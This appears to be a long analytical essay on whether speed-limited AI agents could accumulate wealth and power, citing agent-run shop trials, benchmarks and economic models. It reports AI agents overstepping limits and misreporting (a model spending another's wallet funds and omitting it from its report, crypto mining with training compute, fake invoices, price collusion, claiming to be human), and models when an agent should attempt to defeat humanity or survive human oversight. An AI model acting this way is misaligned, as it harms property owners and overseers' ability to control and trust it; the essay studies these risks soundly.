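
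This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Companies that delegate more to AI outcompete those that insist on human oversight, and delegating is sensible from each company's point of view. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild form, in which people stay prosperous while their share of economic influence shrinks, and a severe form, in which people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

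Unlike the plan of a single patient agent, this process needs no long-term goals or patience, and no particular system has to survive. A company that shuts down one AI agent will probably replace it with another, so it still depends on AI. A speed limit would weaken one of the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since companies delegate partly to get faster decisions. It would affect the others less, because slowed systems could still be cheap, work without rest and run in large numbers.

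A patient agent could benefit from this trend, since people would be handing control to machines without any effort on its part. But it would not necessarily gain the power they gave up. If thousands of AI systems with different goals ran the economy, a single agent might have no more say than one company has today. People would have lost influence without anyone else gaining enough to direct the result.

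Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different kind of accumulation in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The harms include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption. Her account is about the build-up of fragility, which is no use to anyone. A patient owner would have strong reasons to prevent such a collapse, because its bonds, contracts and power stations would lose their value along with everyone else's.

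In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both accounts for including only the feedback that makes things worse. In his view, they show a society moving towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight over it. He expects some social forces, such as attachment and the difficulty of reversing earlier choices, to entrench AI. He expects others to work against it, including reactance, the tendency to push back when one's freedom seems under threat. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that it may fail because companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them.

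The history of accumulated fortunes gives Jedlička some support. Edward I restricted gifts of land to the Church, and Parliament acted against trusts like Thellusson's long before any of them had grown dangerous. But in those cases people could see who was accumulating and pass a law against it, as they could with a single AI agent that had bought up a country's warehouses. It is much less clear whom they would legislate against if a million companies had each, for its own good reasons, handed a few more decisions to a machine.

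## How well do today's AI agents earn and keep resources?

To accumulate resources patiently, an AI agent would have to earn more than it costs to run, invest the surplus and hold on to it for decades. Nobody has observed an agent for that long. Since 2025, however, several companies have given agents real money and told them to make more, and most of those agents have lost some of it.

### Shops with real customers

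Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, which tests AI agents and runs similar machines in other offices. People have to fill the shelves for the agents. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), its staff will restock a machine for a fee if the agent asks.

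The office shop lost money. Anthropic reported that employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and that it once claimed to be human. A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools and added shops in New York and London. This time the business made a profit, according to the technology site The Decoder, but people could still manipulate the agent and it made legal errors.

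Andon Labs then ran a much harder test. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique on an expensive San Francisco street, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Luna ordered stock, set prices, and hired and scheduled staff, who did the physical work and sometimes overruled it. For example, Luna planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it about every item, but the employees labelled the goods anyway.

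Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that Luna had about $62,000 left after about four months. The shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 sales, while the computing that ran Luna had cost about $26,000. If the computing bill came out of the same budget, the shop spent roughly $63,000 and would have lost about $12,000 even with free computing.

A slower Luna might have lost less money. The shop's sales presumably depend far more on its location, stock and prices than on how much its manager thinks. An agent that did a tenth of the thinking might have sold nearly as much, and it would have saved about $23,000.

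### A simulated year

Agents do far better in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from one vending machine without human help. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. As of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 at the end of the year over five runs. Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182.

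GPT-6 Astra multiplied $500 by 31 in a year, making an average of about $41 a day. This is closer to a salary than to compounding, because one machine holds a limited amount of stock and serves one street. Once the machine is full, the agent can't use extra cash to earn more from it. In the savings formula, the $41 a day belongs in s, the yearly saving, and doesn't measure r, the return on what the agent already has. To compound, the agent would have to buy more machines or invest elsewhere.

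The simulation is more informative about speed. Andon Labs reports that a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens per run. Spread over a real year, that is two or three tokens per second, less than half the rate that Aguirre thought would keep pace with human thought. At his figure for the original GPT-4, three tokens per second requires about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, far below his cap of 10^20. Reading emails and notes would add to this, perhaps a great deal, but the total would still be well under the cap. An agent under a strict speed limit could probably run this business in real time and earn just as much.

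The simulation leaves out most of the difficulty of finding customers, who turn up according to the season, the weather and the price. The agent also has the location to itself. Andon Labs runs another version in which several agents compete on the same street and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reported that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

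### Three days with real money

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which agents had to find their own customers. Three leading models each thought up and ran five real businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited messages, human help and any product that a customer could get by asking a chatbot. GPT-6.2 Astra still filed 21 requests for human help, and some tasks did go to a person.

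All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of computing.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won because it did very little. It spent little on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service and turned away people who wanted to buy. All 15 agents, including Astra, would have done better by leaving their $1,000 in the bank.

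Fable's best sellers were funeral programmes printed the same day and energy reports that builders need for permits. It took in $698 and lost $1,013 over its five businesses, so it must have spent about $1,711. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover its spending. Few businesses run by people make a profit in their first three days either, so Andon Labs' conclusion that the models are getting close seems fair.

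Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, set fewer rules and got worse behaviour. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done (the company cancelled the invoices), and another had bombarded job seekers with email. The seven also used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, which was more than the $300 each was given.

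Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the test, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. In an earlier 24-hour trial, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working iPhone app and $350. It made reasonable improvements to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no revenue, and the balance fell to $250.50.

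These agents lacked customers and people with a reason to trust them, not computing speed. A slow agent could build up both over the years if it behaved well. Fake invoices would ruin that plan, since banks and payment companies close accounts for much smaller offenses. An agent that cheats to earn quickly is therefore unlikely to keep its money for long.

### Trading

Trading is an obvious choice for an agent because it requires no customers. In late 2025 the firm Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives autonomously with $10,000 for a little over two weeks. Two made money and four lost money, but the contest was too short to separate skill from luck. If a trader beat the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, with typical yearly swings of 20 points around that average, statisticians would usually want about 16 years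 of results before ruling out chance.

Many businesses that advertise trading agents may not have any. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a group of computer scientists from several universities, surveyed more than 1,900 projects that combine AI agents with cryptocurrency. On most platforms, they found no clear evidence that agents executed trades on their own, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. People who bought the platforms' tokens lost a combined $191.7 million, and the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains.

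A patient agent does not need trading skill if it only holds shares or housing. But it must first have money to invest, and most agents would have to earn that money by working.

### What 41.3% on freelance work means

The best evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects, such as game development and architectural design, that clients once paid professionals to do. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

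To turn such a score into income, we need to know what the agent spends. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define an agent as self-funding when

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

over some period. Suppose a project pays $200, the client pays only for good work, and each attempt costs the agent $20. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent earns $5 on average and loses $15 per attempt. At 41.3%, it earns about $83 and makes a profit of $63. On these invented prices, then, thirteen months of progress took the agent from a hopeless business to a good one.

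But agents in the index don't have to find their own projects. A real freelancer has to find clients, agree on a price, deal with changes and get paid, and the businesses in Andon Labs' test mostly failed at finding clients. A client who gets bad work more than half the time will also go elsewhere. If successes were independent, an agent with a 41.3% success rate would have about a 1% chance of satisfying all of its first five clients.

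An agent could avoid most of that damage if it knew which projects it could do well and took only those. Current models don't seem to be good at this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

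The agent may not be able to keep charging its fee either. If any client can use Fable 5.2 directly, an agent built on it can't charge much more than the model costs to run.

Very small surpluses may already be possible. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running that model continuously would cost about $168 a week, so an agent with the same income and no other costs would have about $32 left. Saving that much every week at a 7% annual return would produce about $157,000 after 30 years, but the agent almost certainly couldn't keep that up, because income from mass-produced blog posts is likely to stop long before then. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves over long periods, and no comprehensive benchmark that measured both what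 agents earn and what they cost.

### Judgement and long tasks

Blume and Easley's work on markets implies that a patient agent also needs to forecast well, and AI systems now do. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small that spring, but a year earlier it had been 20 points.

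This removes one reason to think an AI owner would lose its money through bad judgement. It doesn't show that an AI could beat the market, because prices already reflect what good forecasters expect. Contest questions also have to resolve within months, so they don't test the decades-long forecasts that an owner planning for 2060 needs to get right.

Agents can also work on longer tasks than before. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon would reach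 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little under two years.

Because METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, slowing an agent down need not shorten its time horizon. An agent slowed tenfold could in principle still do the same 27-hour task, taking ten times as long. But the measure is a poor guide to whether an agent would stick to a plan. Its tasks are mostly in software and have a clear end, and a 50% success rate is far too low for anything that depends on many steps. An agent that had to complete ten such tasks in a row, with no chance to recover from a failure, would succeed about one time in a thousand.

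Looking after an index fund is far easier than any of these tasks, but time horizons don't measure whether an agent would keep doing it for thirty years.

### Wallets

An agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it. The agents in Andon Labs' test had ordinary bank accounts and debit cards, but got them through the company's platform. Banks and most stockbrokers want to know which person or company is responsible for an account.

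A person doesn't need to give a name to use a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever has its secret key, a long number, can spend its contents, and software can hold a key as easily as a person can. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) argued that these technologies have unusual properties that could let AI agents do new kinds of harm. Paying with cryptocurrency has since become easier. Qu and colleagues list services that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, so an agent can already pay for the model it runs on. New payment standards such as x402 let a program pay a small fee to a website automatically.

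In June 2026, IC3 released *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a long survey of the field. In it, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warned of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which they define as agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could build one deliberately, or an agent built to provide a service could escape and copy itself. They ask how anyone would detect and stop such an agent on a decentralised network, where no single party has the authority or ability to step in.

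The survey presents this as an approaching danger. In the studies it cites, existing models could make a working copy of themselves on the same machine. They could also do many of the steps needed to spread to other companies' computers but could not complete the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. The survey also relies on METR's older estimate that time horizons double every seven months. The newer estimate is about half that, so there may be less time to prepare than the survey suggests.

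According to Crypto Valley Journal's summary of the same survey, a wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval but doesn't make it more intelligent or harder to shut down. If the people who run the agent's computer turn it off, the money stays in the wallet unspent.

A wallet is also a poor place to keep savings for thirty years. Most payments between agents use stablecoins, tokens worth one dollar each. Allen and colleagues note that the two main issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions require it. A stablecoin that pays no interest loses about a quarter of its buying power in ten years if prices rise by 3% a year. Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, but its price swings widely. Transactions are also final, so an agent whose key was stolen could not ask a bank to reverse the theft.

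### Money taken to finish a job

One AI system has already used funds it had no right to. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it working on a test network, where transactions require tokens with little real value. The model couldn't get free tokens, so it found someone else's wallet and paid the fees from that. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet*, reported that the model had considered whether this was allowed and decided it was acceptable. The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only in an audit three months later.

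This is a plain case of instrumental behaviour, since the model took the tokens only because the task needed them. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of a tendency to accumulate. The model took roughly what the fees required and had no further use for money once the app worked. A patient agent, by contrast, would gather resources before it had any particular use for them, and it would avoid such a small theft because it could lose everything else it owned if the theft were discovered.

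OpenAI was most concerned that the model had replaced the owner's permission with its own judgement about harm. A patient agent that reasoned this way would be more dangerous than one that respected other people's property. The three-month delay before anyone noticed is also worrying, though OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

Another case looks a little more like accumulation. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent that, without being asked, mined cryptocurrency with computing power meant for its own training. Mining brings in money, but one episode of it falls far short of a plan to keep and invest the proceeds.

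### From earning to keeping

AI agents have earned a profit in a simulation and in office shops where people stocked the shelves. No agent tested so far has reliably covered all its costs, including computing, while finding its own customers in the open market. If results keep improving at the current rate, one could do so within a year or two.

Today's agents are capable of saving. GPT-6.2 Astra kept 91% of its money in Andon Labs' test, mainly by not spending it. But it did so over three days and had been told to maximise profit, so the result is weak evidence of whether an agent would choose to save for its own purposes.

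Reinvestment makes wealth compound, but it is the step with the least evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that Andon Labs' vending machine led to AI-run stores and cafes within about a year. People decided on that expansion and funded it, including Luna's $100,000, which came from Andon Labs. No agent in these tests put its profits into assets that then earned more, even though buying shares in a fund would be among the easiest things an agent with a brokerage account could do.

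Keeping wealth for years is untested, because the longest of these trials with real money have lasted months. Two of them suggest what might go wrong. Between the first and second phases of Project Vend, Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with newer versions, so the shop continued under a manager that had never dealt with its customers. In August 2026, Luna needed a reminder of the attendance rules before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written those rules itself and forgotten them.

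## Would faster rivals leave a slow agent behind?

Suppose an agent gets past these difficulties and its wealth grows by 7% a year for decades. Its rivals' wealth grows too. If a faster rival earns 12%, the ratio between the two fortunes also grows exponentially, and after t years it has changed by a factor of

(1.12 / 1.07)^t

If both start with the same amount of money, the rival is about four times as rich after 30 years, even though the slow agent has 7.6 times what it started with. After 100 years the rival is 96 times as rich. A head start only delays the point at which the rival overtakes the slow agent. A slow agent that begins with ten times as much money loses its lead after about 50 years.

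Steady growth may even flatter the slow agent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on AI and economic power, considers economies whose growth rate rises with their size. This might happen if output could buy more AI workers, who would then produce more output. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches, after t years,

Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1. The larger is three times as big as the smaller after 25 years, six times after 40 and 51 times after 49. (The formula gives the larger one an infinite size in year 50, so it can't hold for long.) Both economies follow the same rule, so a small agent in such a world would fall behind even if it were as quick as its rivals.

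These comparisons leave out trade and investment between the competitors. Forethought points out that when countries trade, the whole trading bloc grows together, and a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else alone. An investor is even less isolated because it can buy shares in its rivals. If fast companies return 12% a year to their shareholders, a slow agent that owns their shares earns 12% too. The objection therefore applies mainly to what an agent earns by its own work and to rivals that don't sell shares, which might include an uncapped AI agent accumulating for itself.

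### When falling behind matters

For many purposes, an agent doesn't need as much money as its rivals. With $7.6 million, it can pay for its computing, keep a lawyer and employ a few people, even if a rival has $30 million. Relative wealth matters when both want the same scarce thing, such as the only power station in a region, and in lawsuits, elections and wars, which tend to have one winner. It also matters indirectly, because other people's growing wealth pushes up wages and land prices.

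Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, uses a formula that covers the range between these situations. In his model, AI replaces all human labour at some unknown date, and households divide up the AI labour according to how rich they are at that moment. If there were only two owners, with wealth a and b, the owner of a would get a share of

a^λ / (a^λ + b^λ)

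When λ is 0, both get the same amount. When λ is 1, they get shares in proportion to their wealth, and when λ is very large, the richer one gets nearly everything. Maresca thinks λ could be well above 1 because the wealthiest may gain disproportionate control over AI. The table applies the formula to a slow agent whose wealth grows at 7% and a fast one whose wealth grows at 12%, starting from equal wealth.

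| λ | Slow agent's share if AI arrives after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 20% |
| 2 | 29% | 6% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.4% |

In this model the division happens only once, so the contest could end in year ten, before an agent that planned to be rich in 60 years had built up its wealth.

Households in the model expect this and start saving for it. When λ is 1, one-year interest rates rise to about 10% or 16%, depending on which forecast of AI's arrival households believe, compared with about 3% when λ is 0. At first households save around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Because the households are identical, no household's share rises.

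This hurts a patient owner, who gains on other people only while they spend more of their wealth. If everyone began saving for the same contest, patience would stop being an advantage. But the race would probably be less futile than the model implies. The model fixes the amount of labour and the forecast of AI's arrival, whereas real savings would pay for data centres that might make AI arrive sooner or do more. Its households are also identical, so it can't show what would happen to one slower than the rest.

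### Who else has to be slow

How far behind a slow agent falls also depends on who else has to obey the speed limit.

If the cap binds every AI system, the agent's rivals are people and other capped agents. No rival can then grow faster just by thinking faster than the cap allows, so the objection is much weaker. Some fast competitors would remain, since programs that trade shares in millionths of a second need little computation and could easily stay below Aguirre's cap. Slow rivals could also be numerous. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, though that is an upper bound and assumes they run on cheap models.

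If the cap binds only some systems, for instance those in one country, a slow agent can still copy its faster rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries developing AI, one of them ahead. The country behind advances at a speed a through its own research and also closes a share δ of the gap each month by copying. If the leader advances at a steady speed ν, the gap settles at

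(ν − a) / δ

In Gan's main example, δ is about 10.6%, so a slow agent whose own research ran at a tenth of the leader's speed would end up about 8.5 months behind and stay there. If it did no research, it would be 9.4 months behind. The gap in ability would keep widening if the leader's progress sped up, but copying would still help the slow agent far more than its own research would.

Rivals' reliance on copying also protects a leader that slows down. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader stops completely, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up. The leader could stay ahead by putting 0.86% of its computing into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. With 0.5%, it would lose its lead after about 20 months. Gan chose these numbers as illustrations and did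 not measure them, but the example suggests that a leader could slow down a great deal before losing its place.

Finally, a few people might break a cap meant for everyone. People already evade limits on AI hardware. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Suppose that cheating raises an agent's yearly return from 7% to 12%, but the authorities catch some cheaters each year and take everything they own. If they catch more than about 4.5% a year, the cheaters' combined wealth grows more slowly than that of agents that obey. If they catch 10%, only about four of every 100 cheaters are left after 30 years. Each survivor is nearly four times as rich as a law-abiding agent, but together they have only a sixth as much as 100 law-abiding agents. A slow agent could tolerate these survivors in most markets, but in a contest with one winner,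 a single surviving cheater could be enough to beat it.

However, a cheater may not keep its lead. Gan considers a follower that secretly keeps researching from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. After restarting, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is slow and it no longer has anyone to copy. Gan notes that a temporary lead could still be decisive if the cheater found a way to use it before then.

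### What speed earns in the stock market

Speed is worth most where everyone sees the same opportunity at once. When news changes the value of a share, some traders' offers to buy or sell become out of date, and other traders race to accept them before their owners can cancel. Ordinary market data record only the winners of these races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, from 43 trading days in 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the average prize was about £2. Six firms won 82% of the races.

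Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. American shares have historically returned 6.6% a year after inflation, so a slow investor would need about $76 billion to earn the same amount. Any of the 19 people with more than $100 billion could expect to earn more from an index fund than all the winners of these races combined, without paying for microwave links and undersea cables.

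The races also cost slow investors very little. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 purchase, and conclude that ordinary households need not worry about it when saving for retirement. An agent that buys shares and sells them 30 years later pays this cost twice. An agent that replaced all its shares 50 times a year would lose about 0.5% of its money annually, which is another reason for a slow agent to trade rarely.

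The $5 billion covers only profits from trading shares by reacting first to public information, so it leaves out other kinds of fast trading. Medallion, which looks for less obvious patterns, could make about $4 billion a year on its own. Even so, what fast traders earn from speed is tiny compared with what the world's shareholders earn by waiting. An AI with a limit on its own computation might still compete for the profits from speed, because it could own a simple, very fast trading program.

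### Where speed decides more

A race to build better AI is much more dangerous for a slow competitor. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which predicts that AI systems will eventually do most or all AI research themselves, so the best system will improve fastest. On this view, any actor who reached this point with even a small lead could make it insurmountable. An agent under a strict speed limit would have almost no chance of winning such a race.

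So far, leads in AI have been hard to keep. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and it attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion. Yet *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that these advantages have not produced a lasting gap in capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that competitors could catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, unless its developer could keep out the best-resourced attackers. Forethought thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

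Once AI does the research, copying the leader could stop being possible just when a lead matters most. A reader replying to the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would then decline sharply, because no human researchers would know the important secrets. A slow agent could stay out of the race and buy shares in the likely winner, but those shares might be worth nothing if the winner became powerful enough to ignore its shareholders.

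An agent can't stay out of cyber defence in the same way, because it has to protect whatever it owns. If it takes two hours at full speed to find and repair a security flaw, a tenfold slowdown could leave the flaw open for 20 hours, and a single break-in could undo decades of saving. Attackers may also come in large numbers. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an evaluation at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 AI agents, about 700 of which took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A slow agent would do better to leave its money with a bank and pay a fast security firm to guard everything else, though it would then depend on their loyalty.

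### Keeping up with newer models

Even without a direct contest, an agent's work loses value as newer models do the same work for less. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest for new abilities, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

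*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what customers pay.

Suppose an agent keeps its original model and the price of its work falls 13-fold every year. If it earns $100,000 in its first year, it earns about $7,700 in the second and $590 in the third. Over its whole life it earns about $108,000, only 8% more than in the first year. With a 4.7-fold fall, the total is still only about $127,000. Actual prices would probably fall more slowly, since clients also pay for reliability and for someone to take responsibility. But an agent that depended on one model might have to earn most of its seed capital within a year or two, and slow thinking would hurt it most during that time.

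The agent's existing investments would be much safer, because a share pays the same dividend even if its owner's model is out of date. The agent could also use its wealth to rent newer models, and each year the same sum would buy far more thinking. A cap on FLOP/s need not prevent this. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI has fallen six times faster than the price of computing, so much of the fall must come from something other than cheaper chips. To the extent that the fall comes from software that needs fewer operations, an agent could become steadily more capable without exceeding its cap.

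The newer models might not share the agent's goals, so handing its wealth to one of them would carry the same risks as any replacement. The agent could instead remain the owner and hire a newer model to invest for it, much as people hire a fund manager. The model would then only have to follow instructions, which should work well enough for choosing investments.

Hiring a more capable model would work much less well for a secret plan to gain power. A model with good values might refuse to help, or might report its employer. If the model had bad values, it might take the money for itself, and its less capable employer might not notice. An ageing agent with dangerous aims would therefore have to supervise an AI more capable than itself, which is a problem people already face.

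### A fight among many AIs

Newer models could also have plans of their own. Suppose that many AI agents each want to use all the world's resources for a different purpose. They are then as dangerous to one another as they are to people. An agent that waits becomes stronger, but more of these rivals appear in the meantime. If P is its chance of defeating humanity, and N is the number of evenly matched AI contenders, including itself, its chance of ending up in control is

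P / N

Take an agent whose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half each year. It does best to wait about 6.6 years, until P reaches 100%. By then there are about 15 contenders, so its chance of ending up in control is only 6.8%. If P instead grows by half each year and N doubles, waiting lowers its chance, so it should act immediately, even though that chance is only 1%. An agent whose P grew by only 7% a year should wait only if its rivals multiplied even more slowly. On this argument, a slow agent that wanted everything would be more likely to make a hopeless early attempt than to accumulate for decades.

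Several agents might share what they know and grow faster together. But each would know that the others meant to destroy it eventually, so each would have a reason to strike first. An agent could also win people's trust by informing on the others. If one came close to victory, the rest would have a reason to help people stop it.

The argument probably overstates how many enemies an agent would have. A million agents running on the same model might have similar goals and count as one contender. Agents with different goals could also bargain, each accepting a share of what it wanted in proportion to its strength, since they would lose less that way than by fighting. They would need a way to make these agreements binding. People at war often lack one, but AI systems might manage it if they could inspect each other's code.

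A more basic weakness is the assumption that no agent would settle for less than everything. Companies that want the same customers coexist for decades, partly because courts make violence a worse option than trade. An agent content with a large lawful fortune would see other AI agents as customers, suppliers and possible investments as well as rivals. It would still lose business to faster ones, but it wouldn't have to defeat them.

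### When slower growth wins

Fast growth can also be fragile. Lo and Zhao model competition between AI lineages, which are families of systems that share things like model weights and computing resources, so one failure can hit every member at once. People then help restore some of the systems and may favour those that have benefited them. A lineage that uses some of its resources to help people grows more slowly in normal times but loses less in a disaster.

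In the long run, the lineage with the fastest compound growth prevails, and that growth has to include rare disasters, since one can cancel many good years. As an invented example, suppose that a fast lineage grows by 12% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 60% in the tenth. A slower one grows by 7% in the good years and shrinks by only 10% in the bad one, because people help it recover. The fast lineage averages about 1.0% growth a year and the slow one 5.2%. If they start at the same size, the slow lineage is 3.3 times as large after 30 years, even though it grows more slowly in most years.

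The slower lineage in this model is slow because it helps people, and a speed limit alone would not give an agent the same protection. People would also have to be able to tell which systems had helped them. Lo and Zhao find that the advantage can disappear if people judge this badly, if AI systems learn to recover without them, or if there are too many systems for people to help them all. An agent that relied on this help would need people to keep control over which systems to restore, and they could use that control to leave it switched off.

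## Does slowness give people time to stop the agent?

An agent that needs 30 years to become powerful also has to get through 30 years in which people could stop it. Its prospects depend on the hazard rate, h, the chance per year that people shut it down, alter it, replace it or take its assets. If h stays the same, the agent's chance of lasting t years is

e^(−ht)

While the agent lasts, its resources grow as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. If it has nothing left once people stop it, its expected resources after t years are their starting value times

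e^((g − h)t)

The table applies this, year by year, to agents that each start with $1 million and earn 7% annually. An agent that nobody stops has $7.6 million after 30 years.

| Yearly chance of being stopped | One agent lasts 30 years | At least one of 100 independent agents lasts | Average value of $1 million after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | over 99.9% | $5.6 million |
| 5% | 21% | over 99.9% | $1.6 million |
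| 10% | 4% | 99% | $323,000 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 12% | $9,400 |

At a 7% return, the average grows only if the yearly chance of being stopped is below about 6.5%. More generally, an agent needs ln(M) / g years to multiply its resources M-fold, so its chance of doing so is

M^(−h/g)

If h equals g, the agent has a 10% chance of growing tenfold and a 1% chance of growing a hundredfold. If h is half of g, those chances are 32% and 10%. If h is twice g, they are 1% and 0.01%.

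The delay from slow thinking gives people more time to stop the agent. At a 7% return, a tenfold cut in savings sets an agent back 34 years, which is long enough to matter even if the agent's whole wait lasts centuries. An agent with a 10% chance of being stopped each year has less than a 3% chance of lasting those extra 34 years, compared with 71% if the yearly chance is 1%. The delay therefore helps people only if they are watching the agent.

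At a 7% annual return, the agent would need 608 years to acquire 1% of the world's wealth, and on these terms it seems very unlikely to last that long. To have even odds of doing so, it would need a hazard rate of about 0.11%, or roughly one chance in 900 each year. A fund that could earn 40% a year without limit would need 53 years, and it would have even odds of lasting that long at a hazard rate of 1.3%.

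### A hundred agents instead of one

If each agent has a 10% chance of being stopped each year, any one agent will almost certainly be stopped within 30 years, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 will last that long. This is less alarming than it looks, because on average only about four of the 100 survive, and together they own about $32 million, down from the group's initial $100 million. A lone survivor with $7.6 million is no threat to anyone, except perhaps in a contest that a single agent could win.

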